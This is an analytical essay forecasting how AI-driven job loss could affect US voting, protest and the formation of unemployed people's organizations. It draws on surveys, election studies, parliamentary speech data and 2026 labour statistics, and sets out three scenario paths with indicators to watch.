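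The two experiments suggest that direct experience of AI can change which policies people want even when it doesn't frighten them, and that a general warning may have much less effect. Neither experiment measured whether people became more likely to vote, protest or join a group.

### What people say they would miss

Compensation may also disappoint people because a job gives them more than money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. It grouped them by what they valued most about work and asked what they would do if they could no longer do their job but received a guaranteed income.

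| Main reason for valuing work | Share of people | What most would do with a guaranteed income |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | volunteer or care for others (57%) |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | leisure or travel (79%) |
| Community | 23% | volunteer or care for others (51%) |
| Status | 17% | start a business or look for another job (55%) |

The 26% figure for pay is probably too low. About a third of the people in the table rated two or three reasons equally highly, and Jacobs assigned each of them to whichever of those reasons fewer people rated that highly. Someone who called both pay and purpose very important would therefore count as working for purpose. The Indian sample was also mostly urban and university-educated. But one worker in five said they would keep their job even if offered 120% of their salary to leave it, and that result doesn't depend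 on how Jacobs sorted the reasons.

The survey results are more hopeful than those of the Marienthal study, since many people say they would volunteer to replace at least some of what they lost. But the survey assumed they would have a secure income, which the villagers of Marienthal lacked, and people with jobs may overestimate how energetic they would be if they were out of work.

In the same survey, people who worked mainly for pay had the bleakest view of AI's political effects and were the most eager to tear down existing institutions. But among people who valued work for other reasons, pessimism about politics and the belief that the political system is "rigged" rose more sharply with the expectation that AI would harm jobs in their industry. Someone who believes the system is rigged may vote for a party that promises to smash it or may stop voting, and the survey doesn't show which.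 It also compares different people at one point in time, so the pattern may arise because people who already distrust politics also expect the worst from AI.

### AI hiring and the Democratic vote

Only a few studies connect AI to real election results. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found that Democrats did better in the 2024 presidential election, compared with 2020, in counties where more job advertisements asked for AI skills. Researchers found that robots, by contrast, moved votes to the right.

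The study uses a version of the shift-share design:

AI hiring in a county = sum over all occupations of (rise in the AI share of the occupation's job advertisements × occupation's share of the county's jobs around 2009)

A typical increase in the AI share of vacancies, about 0.1 percentage points, was associated with a 3.4-point rise in the Democratic share of the vote. Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons. AI investment improved the local economy, so moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House. It also attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic.

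Even if this is right, it can't show how voters would react to AI layoffs, because advertisements for people with AI skills represent jobs that companies want to fill. A company that replaces 200 claims clerks with software may advertise one such job or none, and the job may be in another state. The measure would not count the clerks. The researchers say they studied an early stage of AI, when it was creating demand for workers. And because a Democrat was president, the results can't show whether voters were rewarding the party in power or making a lasting shift to the left. If voters credit the president for AI hiring, they would presumably blame a president of either party for AI layoffs.

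The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a county with 5,000 open jobs. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share of jobs asking for AI skills means five more such advertisements. An increase of 3.4 points in the Democratic share means 3,400 more votes, or 680 for each advertisement. New residents can't account for many of those votes. If 45% of existing voters and 70% of newcomers vote Democratic, newcomers would have to make up nearly 14% of the electorate to raise the Democratic share by 3.4 points.

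AI advertisements could be a sign of much wider growth, as the researchers suggest. If so, the estimate measures the effect of a booming local economy, or of anything else such counties have in common. The robot studies reduced this problem by using national or European figures for the "shift", but this study takes it from advertisements in the county itself. The researchers found no similar effect between 2016 and 2020, which makes a long-standing trend less likely but doesn't rule out something else that changed after 2020.

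Another result in the same study is hard to reconcile with the first. If Democrats gain 3.4 points and Republicans lose the same amount, the Democratic margin should grow by 6.8 points, but the study reports half a point. The study describes this figure as the Democrats' margin. If it is actually the winner's lead, whichever party won, the two results might be compatible, because Democratic gains would shrink that lead in Republican counties. The direction of the effect could be right, but forecasts should not use its size.

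*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) ranked American counties by how much of their work AI was already helping to automate. Of the 100 most exposed, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, among them Manhattan and San Francisco. They have many programmers, marketers and other office workers. Muro and colleagues attribute the correlation to where such jobs are, not to anyone's reaction to AI. If layoffs follow exposure, which they may not, they would begin in very different places from the factory towns where robots spread.

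### What members of parliament say

Politicians have begun to talk about AI and work, mostly with approval. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched them for words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches that dealt with work and classify their content. In a sample of 538 speeches, the model's judgments of whether a speech was relevant matched a human reader's 98% of the time.

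In 2023, 1.06% of parliamentary speeches mentioned AI, and 18% of those connected it to work. By early 2026, the figures were 1.70% and 33.8%. The share of speeches connecting AI to work therefore tripled, from about one in 520 to one in 175, but such speeches were still rare.

When speakers proposed a response, 55.2% of the proposals were to help firms and governments adopt AI or to invest in it. Another 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it, and 20.6% were to train people. Only 2.3% were to compensate those who lose out, for example through unemployment benefits, a basic income or shorter working hours. The parties differed mainly in whether they saw AI as good or bad for workers.

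| Party family | How it describes AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | a threat in about 90% of speeches | regulate or restrict |
| Greens | more often a threat than an opportunity | evenly split between regulating and promoting |
| Social democrats | a threat and an opportunity about equally often | promote |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives, radical right | an opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | promote |

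(A speech can describe AI as both.) Parties in government were more enthusiastic than parties in opposition, even within the same family.

On AI, radical right parties talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind, much as conservatives do. Their position is the most surprising, because they have won votes from people exposed to robots, apparently without needing to campaign against machines. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties turn economic insecurity into their usual themes of immigration and national decline, which fits the evidence on misdirected blame. A displaced worker who wants a party to slow AI down will mostly find one on the radical left, which is small in many countries.

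Compensation may be less neglected than the 2.3% suggests. A politician who wants higher unemployment benefits can argue for them without mentioning AI, and the study would not count that speech. The study also covers only plenary debates, not campaigns or laws. But it shows that few politicians were preparing voters for large job losses, while most people in the survey by Battiston and colleagues expected some.

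### The 2026 midterms and the votes on data centres

In American politics, Senator Bernie Sanders has linked AI to job losses most directly. In October 2025, as Chueri and Törnberg recount, he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, well over half the total, in ten years. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to new AI data centres. Few others in Washington spoke this way. In speeches up to April 2026, members of the House of Representatives were among the most likely in the 33 parliaments to describe AI as an opportunity for workers.

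The polls gave candidates little reason to choose a side. In February 2026, according to Muro and colleagues, 48% of likely voters had a favourable view of AI and 46% an unfavourable one. A spring survey found more pessimism and support for regulation in both parties, though more among Democrats. Democrats may also have had less reason to campaign on AI because many of the most exposed counties already vote for them. But Arizona and Georgia are closely fought and among the fifteen states most exposed to AI.

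Many young voters did not seem to expect either party to help them. In the Axios poll, 36% of those under 35 trusted neither party to bring down the cost of living, more than trusted the Democrats (26%) or the Republicans (22%). And 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier, even though so many believed someone they knew had lost a job to it. Many people seem to see AI as both a threat to employment and a useful tool, which makes it hard to campaign simply for or against it.

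Voters had much clearer views on data centres. Seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Mills Rodrigo cites, and ballot initiatives against them succeeded in the November midterms. Local protests against construction had become the country's most visible opposition to AI, while unions disagreed about whether to join them.

A data centre is an easier target for protest than an AI layoff. It has a specific site and a known company behind it, and it usually needs permission from local officials, who must decide by a certain date and will want votes later. The protesters in Cutral-Có and South Wales had a similar advantage. Someone whose employer quietly stops hiring has no such target, and even after an open layoff, it can be hard to prove that AI was the reason.

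Opponents of a data centre also don't have to agree about AI. People may vote against one because they worry about electricity bills, water or noise, and 96% of the young adults polled by Axios were worried about the cost of things like rent, groceries and utilities. This range of motives makes a local majority easier to build, but we can't infer from the votes how many people are angry about jobs. Most of the voters presumably had jobs. As in towns where turnout rises with unemployment, a community can mobilize even if its displaced workers don't.

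Residents who can stop a data centre have leverage over the company that wants to build it, because delays are expensive, but they have much less over the employers who use AI. An insurance office in Ohio can run its software on computers in Texas, so a town that keeps a data centre out may give up the construction work and still lose the office jobs. Local votes could slow AI only if so many places refused that companies ran short of sites, or if the votes led Congress to act nationally.

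## Forecasting the politics of AI job loss

By late 2026 some Americans had lost their jobs to AI, but too few for anyone to measure the political effects. A forecast therefore has to combine estimates of how many people will lose work with evidence on earlier job losses. It also has to account for how the jobs disappear, because a hiring freeze displaces nobody, while a mass layoff creates a group of people who share a grievance and a former employer.

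### The American labour market at the end of 2026

Unemployment was low and edging down, but people without work had trouble finding any.

| | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Unemployed people | 7.1 million | 7.1 million | 6.9 million |
| Out of work for 27 weeks or more | 1.9 million | 2.0 million | nearly 2 million |
| Their share of the unemployed | 27.1% | 27.6% | 28.0% |
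| Change in the number of jobs | +3,000 | +144,000 | −6,000 |

The September unemployment figures come from Blake's *Number of Americans unemployed for 6 months has surged ahead of midterms* (2026), the October figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and most of the rest from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

The monthly job counts are unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 29,000 new jobs for September, then revised the figure to 60,000 and later to 3,000. Berger (2026) adds in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the labour force is growing so slowly that a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month keep unemployment steady, so an occasional month of net job losses is normal.

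People disagree about whether the rising share of long-term unemployed among the jobless is a sign of trouble. Demos' *Congress Can't Fix Affordability While Overlooking the Long-Term Unemployed* argues that it is, citing research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that traces the rise almost entirely to lower chances of finding work. Berger thinks the share is misleading, since it rose over the past year only because the number of short-term unemployed fell. Both can be right, because the number of long-term unemployed grew from about 1.1 million in 2023 to 1.9 million but stayed between 1.8 and 2 million for most of 2026.

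Layoffs were rare. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers hired 5.4 million people in September (3.4% of payrolls) and laid off 1.6 million (1%). New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest level on record.

### How many jobs AI has taken

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In June, the bank estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, counted a similar 214,218 since 2023. Employers announced 142,393 of these in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's figures.

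That is about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of all American layoffs. The true number could be higher, because the counts leave out vacancies that companies quietly stop filling, or lower, because executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts that weak sales would have forced anyway.

The monthly numbers vary too much to show a trend. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. But the November cuts came from different companies, as Challenger's chief revenue officer told reporters that the employers citing AI were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies" (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)).

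Young people seem to have lost the most so far. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study from August in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below the expected level. Most of the young people affected were probably never hired for these jobs.

AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction connected to data centres employs 319,000 more people than expected from past trends. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off marketing staff have the skills to do them.

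### Published forecasts of unemployment

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The typical respondent in every group predicted big advances in AI by 2030 but only a small fall in the share of adults who work or look for work.

Economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, they expected unemployment of only 6% in both 2030 and 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). They expected a much larger change in labour force participation, which would fall from 62.6% of adults to 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They were very unsure, however, and the most pessimistic tenth put participation in 2050 below 45% (HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the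 work force*).

One percentage point of participation is about 2.76 million people. By 2030, the rapid scenario would therefore take nearly 10 million people out of the labour force, some of them through ordinary ageing, and add only about 3 million to the unemployed. Political challengers campaign on the unemployment rate. If most people who lose work stop looking for it, the rate will stay near 6% and challengers will have a less alarming figure to cite.

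In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later it was 4%, though the period he gave doesn't end until 2030. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has since also stressed that when AI does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10%.

Goldman's economists fall between these views. They estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of workers in all. They expect most of the layoffs to be delayed until a recession (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Routine office and factory jobs also disappeared mostly during downturns. Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027.

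A total of 9% does not mean that unemployment would rise by nine points, because people find other jobs. A rough rule is:

extra unemployed people = workers displaced per month × average months without work

September's figures imply a labour force of about 169 million, and 9% of that is 15 million people. If AI displaced them evenly over ten years and each spent five months out of work, about 630,000 more people would be unemployed at any time, adding 0.4 points to the unemployment rate. If the displacement took only two years, the rate would rise by 1.9 points. For these job losses to raise the rate from 4% to 10%, all 15 million people would have to lose their jobs within two years and spend an average of 16 months out of work.

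This leaves out the jobs that disappear when people without wages spend less, and the other layoffs that a recession brings. Still, to cause mass unemployment by itself, AI would have to displace people very quickly or leave them without work for a very long time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that people from AI-exposed occupations take about five weeks longer to find a new job, with the largest effect on those aged 35 and over. That delay is a hardship, but it is far short of 16 months.

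*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated a small economy of 250 jobs in which AI workers cost 70% as much as people. Unemployment was about eight to nine percentage points higher just after AI arrived. The difference narrowed to about three points midway through and was over four at the end. Banning dismissals reduced the loss of human jobs from 12.2 to 5.0, so about 40% of the loss came from firms giving jobs to AI instead of hiring someone. The model is too simple to predict the size of these effects in a real country, but it shows how a burst of layoffs could give way to a longer period of slow hiring.

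### Three paths in numbers

Employers could mostly stop hiring, they could lay off many people in a few places or occupations, or unemployment could rise above 10% nationwide. One of these outcomes can lead to another. If Goldman is right, hiring will stay slow until the next recession, when employers will start laying people off.

The table applies rates from earlier studies to each path. It assumes that concentrated layoffs displace a million people in a year and that, at 10% unemployment, 10 million of the 17 million unemployed were laid off.

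| | Slow hiring (6.9 million unemployed) | Concentrated layoffs (1 million displaced) | 10% unemployment (17 million unemployed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes missing compared with similar employed people, at a turnout gap of 4–9 points | 276,000–621,000 | 40,000–90,000 | 680,000–1.5 million |
| Votes lost through unemployment itself, at 1.5–3 points | 104,000–207,000 | 15,000–30,000 | 255,000–510,000 |
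| Members of jobless organizations, at the interwar shares of 0.7–6% | 48,000–414,000 | 7,000–60,000 | 119,000–1 million |
| Extra party members in four years, at the Brazilian rate | almost none | 1,750 | 17,500 |
| Extra local candidates per election, at the Brazilian rate | almost none | 410 | 4,100 |

The estimates of lost votes are a little too high, because some unemployed people are too young to vote or aren't citizens. Even half a million lost votes would be only about 0.3% of the roughly 155 million that Americans cast in 2024, so unemployed people alone are unlikely to change national turnout much on any of these paths.

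The membership figures for slow hiring are clearly too high, since no American organization of unemployed people had close to 48,000 active members in 2026. The interwar shares come from a time of far higher unemployment and very little public help. The Brazilian rates may also be wrong for the United States, where parties have fewer jobs to give their supporters.

In the forecasts below, high confidence means at least an 80% chance, medium confidence means about 60%, and low confidence means little better than a guess.

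### If employers mostly stop hiring

Late 2026 looks like a mild version of this path. Job losses would hardly change turnout (high confidence), and people who had been out of work for months would not return to the polls (medium confidence). In the twenty American elections that Aytaç and colleagues studied, such people returned only when unemployment was above 5.7%.

Young people would be the most likely to lose the habit of voting, as in Sweden, but the effect would build up slowly. If 200,000 people in each birth cohort missed out on steady work in their early twenties, and their turnout fell by three percentage points, each cohort would cast 6,000 fewer votes.

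Protests about lost jobs would remain small (medium confidence). A company that stops recruiting does not announce a date or a decision that protesters could try to reverse. People in exposed jobs would continue to sign petitions, and residents would continue to fight data centres, mostly for reasons other than job loss.

Few additional people would join parties or run for office (low confidence). The Brazilian study covers only people aged 25 or over who lost permanent jobs. Unemployed graduates have free time and no salary to lose, which should make them politically active according to the opportunity-cost argument, but they also have no former colleagues and may never have met a local politician.

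No organization of unemployed Americans would reach 50,000 active members by the end of 2028 (high confidence). Unlike Morocco's graduates, who all want jobs from the same government, young Americans apply to thousands of different companies.

The governing party could still lose elections over the economy. Republicans lost Congress in November 2026, when unemployment was close to 4%. Blake reports that just before the election only 33% of Americans approved of President Trump's handling of the economy, and 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Prices seem to have mattered more than jobs. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes a Brookings researcher who expects the new Democratic majority to propose job incentives and more training. If it does, it will have done so without pressure from an organized movement of unemployed people.

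### If layoffs hit a few places or occupations

A million AI layoffs in a year would add about 5% to the usual number of US layoffs, so most people might not notice them. Their political effect would depend on how concentrated they were.

Exposure to AI is spread more evenly across the country than exposure to robots. Muro and colleagues estimate that AI is already helping to automate between 13% and 17% of work in states such as Massachusetts and California, compared with 10% or 11% in Mississippi, Wyoming and the other least exposed states. Every state is exposed to AI, including those where a lack of factories protected workers from robots. Layoffs may therefore devastate an occupation but be too spread out to devastate a town.

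A single company can still make a big difference to a place. According to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), employers announced 15,790 job cuts in Ohio in November 2026, up from 1,380 a year before, and 10,362 in Missouri, up from 105. If the count follows company headquarters, some of these people may work in other states. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record.

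Turnout in the affected counties would change by less than half a percentage point (medium confidence), and the vote would shift slightly toward the Democrats while a Republican is president (medium confidence). American layoff notices since 1996 have moved votes toward the Democrats, and British people who lost their jobs turned against whichever party was in power. Both patterns favour the Democrats until January 2029. If a Democrat then becomes president, the patterns will conflict, and the direction of the shift will be much harder to predict.

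Protest is most likely on this path, relative to the number of jobs lost (medium confidence). Kurer and colleagues found that people in Europe protest more when their prospects get worse. When a large insurer closes an office in a mid-sized city, people have a company to blame and a deadline for acting. Most of the protesters would probably be colleagues who still had jobs, along with neighbours and local politicians.

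Advance notice would help workers organize. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Its employees have up to four years to organize while the company still needs them, which puts them in a much better position than people who are told by email on their last day.

Layoffs would bring a few hundred to a few thousand people into local politics for every million displaced (low confidence in the number, medium in the direction). Barros and Schmeißer found that dismissed workers became more likely to enter local politics in every kind of municipality they examined, including those with high and low unemployment.

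Organizations of jobless workers would form around a former employer or occupation and have at most tens of thousands of members, and most would disband within two years (medium confidence). Two-thirds of recently displaced Americans had jobs again by January 2026, and a group formed by people who were laid off together loses its purpose when its members are back at work.

### If unemployment rises above 10%

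The United States has had unemployment this high twice in recent times, briefly in October 2009 and for several months in 2020, when it nearly reached 15%. No movement like that of the 1930s appeared either time, which is the best reason to doubt predictions of mass organization.

The party in power would lose votes (high confidence), as governments usually do in bad slumps. National turnout would rise (medium confidence), mostly because people with jobs would vote more. In the early version of Burden and Wichowsky's study, a two-point rise in unemployment went with a one-point rise in turnout. At that rate, a six-point rise in unemployment would raise turnout by three points, or about 7 million voters, though this extrapolates far beyond most of the study's data. Even a third of that effect would add over 2 million voters, several times the number of unemployed people who would stop voting.

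The long-term unemployed would also vote nearly as often as similar people in work (medium confidence). The main reason for doubt is the American robot study, in which turnout fell where robots spread. If people think nobody decided that AI would spread, they may not vote, even in a recession. A recession would make this less likely, though, because challengers could blame the government for the whole downturn without settling how many layoffs AI caused.

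Protests would take place in many cities if public help ended or shrank on a known date (medium confidence). State unemployment benefits often run out after 26 weeks. In November 2026, 28% of unemployed people had been out of work for longer than that. If 17 million people were unemployed, the same share would be 4.8 million people. The share passed 40% after the 2008 crash, and 40% of 17 million would be 6.8 million. In a wave of layoffs that began in March, the first large group of workers would run out of benefits in September, which in some years is a few weeks before an election. If Congress extended benefits in time, as it did in both recent crises, protest would probably stay limited.

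Organizations of unemployed people would have fewer than 200,000 active members at their peak (medium confidence), near the bottom of the interwar range. Online groups could have millions of members, but very few would turn up to protest. Active membership could be much higher if the government gave these organizations a role in paying benefits or handing out jobs, as Belgium and Argentina did.

At the Brazilian rate, about 4,000 more people would run for local office (low confidence). Their effect could outlast the slump. Barros and Schmeißer found that in places where employment fell, voters also elected councillors who were younger, better educated and more often women.

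### Displaced professionals

People with degrees hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI, and their work often involves writing, speaking in public and running meetings. These skills are useful in politics, and people who have them already vote and join groups more often. In Brazil, layoffs drew university graduates into politics more than people with little schooling. Layoffs of professionals could therefore produce more candidates and organizers than the same number of factory layoffs.

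But Sharone found that American professionals also tend to blame themselves for rejections. Many have savings, severance pay and a chance of another good job, so it makes sense for them to spend their time applying for jobs rather than campaigning.

The tech industry is an early test, having announced 178,450 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, more than any other industry. The people affected included many skilled writers and programmers, but the largest known protest by dismissed workers was a letter with about 600 signatures. Many of them may have found work, so a stronger reaction could still come later. The small protest suggests that education makes organizing easier without giving people a reason to do it.

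Professionals may also organize only for themselves, as Morocco's graduates did. An association of former actuaries would presumably ask for retraining and licensing rules before it asked for higher benefits for warehouse workers.

### When high earners face the risk

People with low incomes usually face the highest risk of unemployment, so well-paid voters have little reason to want generous benefits. Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger (2012), in *Insecure Alliances*, argued that support for the welfare state depends on how much low income and high risk overlap. They compared support for unemployment insurance across countries, and support for different programmes within the United States. Support was narrower and opinion more divided where the poor and the insecure were mostly the same people.

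Suppose that among 100 voters, 40 have low incomes and 30 are at risk of losing their jobs. If all 30 also have low incomes, only 40 voters have a personal reason to support better benefits. If only ten of the 30 have low incomes, 60 voters have such a reason, which is a majority. AI could create that majority by threatening better-paid workers such as programmers and analysts, even if the total number of people at risk stayed the same.

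High earners might want a different kind of unemployment insurance, though. In a state that pays at most $500 a week, someone who earned $3,000 gets back only a sixth of that. That person gains from a higher maximum but not from easier access for part-time workers or longer help for the poorest. People who see AI doing their own job may also prefer to restrict the technology, as in the experiment by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig.

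Workers also have to feel at risk, and in March 2026 about half of American workers still saw little risk to themselves. Well-paid workers could plausibly form a majority for better insurance after a year of visible professional layoffs, but not while most of the lost jobs are ones that young people never get. Such a majority would also need a party willing to act on its demands.

### When employers need fewer workers everywhere

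In the past, automation weakened workers in one industry while other industries still needed people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI replaced human labour and thinking in many areas at once. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to take part. If institutions no longer needed them, people could gradually lose influence over the economy and the state without any sudden takeover by AI.

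Unemployed people can't strike, but some of their biggest successes, such as those in La Matanza in 2000 and South Wales in 1935, came with help from workers who could. If AI could keep goods moving and the power on, unemployed people would lose the leverage they get from their allies' ability to strike.

Job loss could make the remaining workers more powerful. If 100 people produce goods worth $100,000 a day, a strike costs the company $1,000 a day per striker. If five people and an AI system produce the same amount, and the system can't run without them, a strike costs $20,000 a day per striker. Electricians and data-centre technicians may be in this position for years. But five people are easier to pay off than 100, and they may not care about the 95 who lost their jobs.

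Unemployed people have also won concessions without any control over production, by blocking highways, occupying relief offices and frightening politicians who faced an election. AI doesn't take away their vote. Kulveit and colleagues might answer that a government with less need for people's taxes and labour would have less reason to respect their votes, but that danger is more distant than anything in the three paths.

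*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such scenarios combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted technological progress. People who see their livelihoods disappearing might well interrupt that progress. The Swing rioters tried to, but the machines they attacked stood in barns and were easier to reach than a program running in another state.

Workers would lose only part of their leverage over the next few years. Even in the economists' rapid scenario, about 55% of American adults would have jobs in 2030, compared with 59% in late 2026. Office workers whose tasks AI can already do would lose bargaining power long before nurses or electricians, so a general strike could still be effective after a strike by insurance clerks had become useless.

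### Signs to watch in 2027 and 2028

The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish the jobs figures for December 2026 on 8 January 2027 and those for November 2027 on 3 December 2027. By the December release, the figures should show which path the country is on. The thresholds in the table are judgments, and three months in a row beyond a threshold are much stronger evidence than one.

| Figure | Latest value in 2026 | Slow hiring | Concentrated layoffs | Heading for 10% unemployment |
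|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% (November) | below 5.5% | below 6% | above 6% and rising by half a point in three months |
| Monthly hires as a share of payrolls | 3.4% (September) | below 3.5% | little change | below 3% |
| New benefit claims per week, four-week average | 195,000 (early November) | below 250,000 | double the previous year's level in a few states | above 400,000 nationally |
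| Announced job cuts blamed on AI, per month | 20,992 (November) | below 40,000 | above 40,000, mostly in a few industries | above 100,000, in most industries |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs | 80.7% (November) | slips below 80% | little change | below 78% |

The last row uses the share of people with jobs because the unemployment rate can mislead by leaving out people who have given up looking for work. Counting only ages 25 to 54 removes most of the effect of retirement.

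The November 2026 election was the first political test. The Census Bureau asked Americans afterward whether they had voted, and it usually publishes the answers the following spring. One theory holds that the long-term unemployed return to voting when unemployment is high. Unemployment was near 4%, so the theory predicts that people who had been out of work for many months voted no more often than those who had just lost their jobs. If they voted more often, that would be evidence against the theory.

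Union figures for 2026 are due early in 2027. If the unionization rate in computer occupations rises clearly above 4.4%, that would suggest professionals are organizing while they still have jobs. Slow hiring alone probably wouldn't cause such a rise, so fear of layoffs would be the likelier explanation.

Protest attendance is a better measure of jobless organizations' strength than online membership. Three protests of at least 10,000 people in different cities within six months, with unemployed people's groups among the main organizers, would be far more than the campaigns of 2020 and 2021 achieved. If that happened before the presidential election on 7 November 2028 with unemployment still below 6%, the forecast for slow hiring would be wrong. If unemployment passed 10% and stayed there for a year without any such protests, the forecast for mass unemployment would have overestimated how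 readily jobless people protest.
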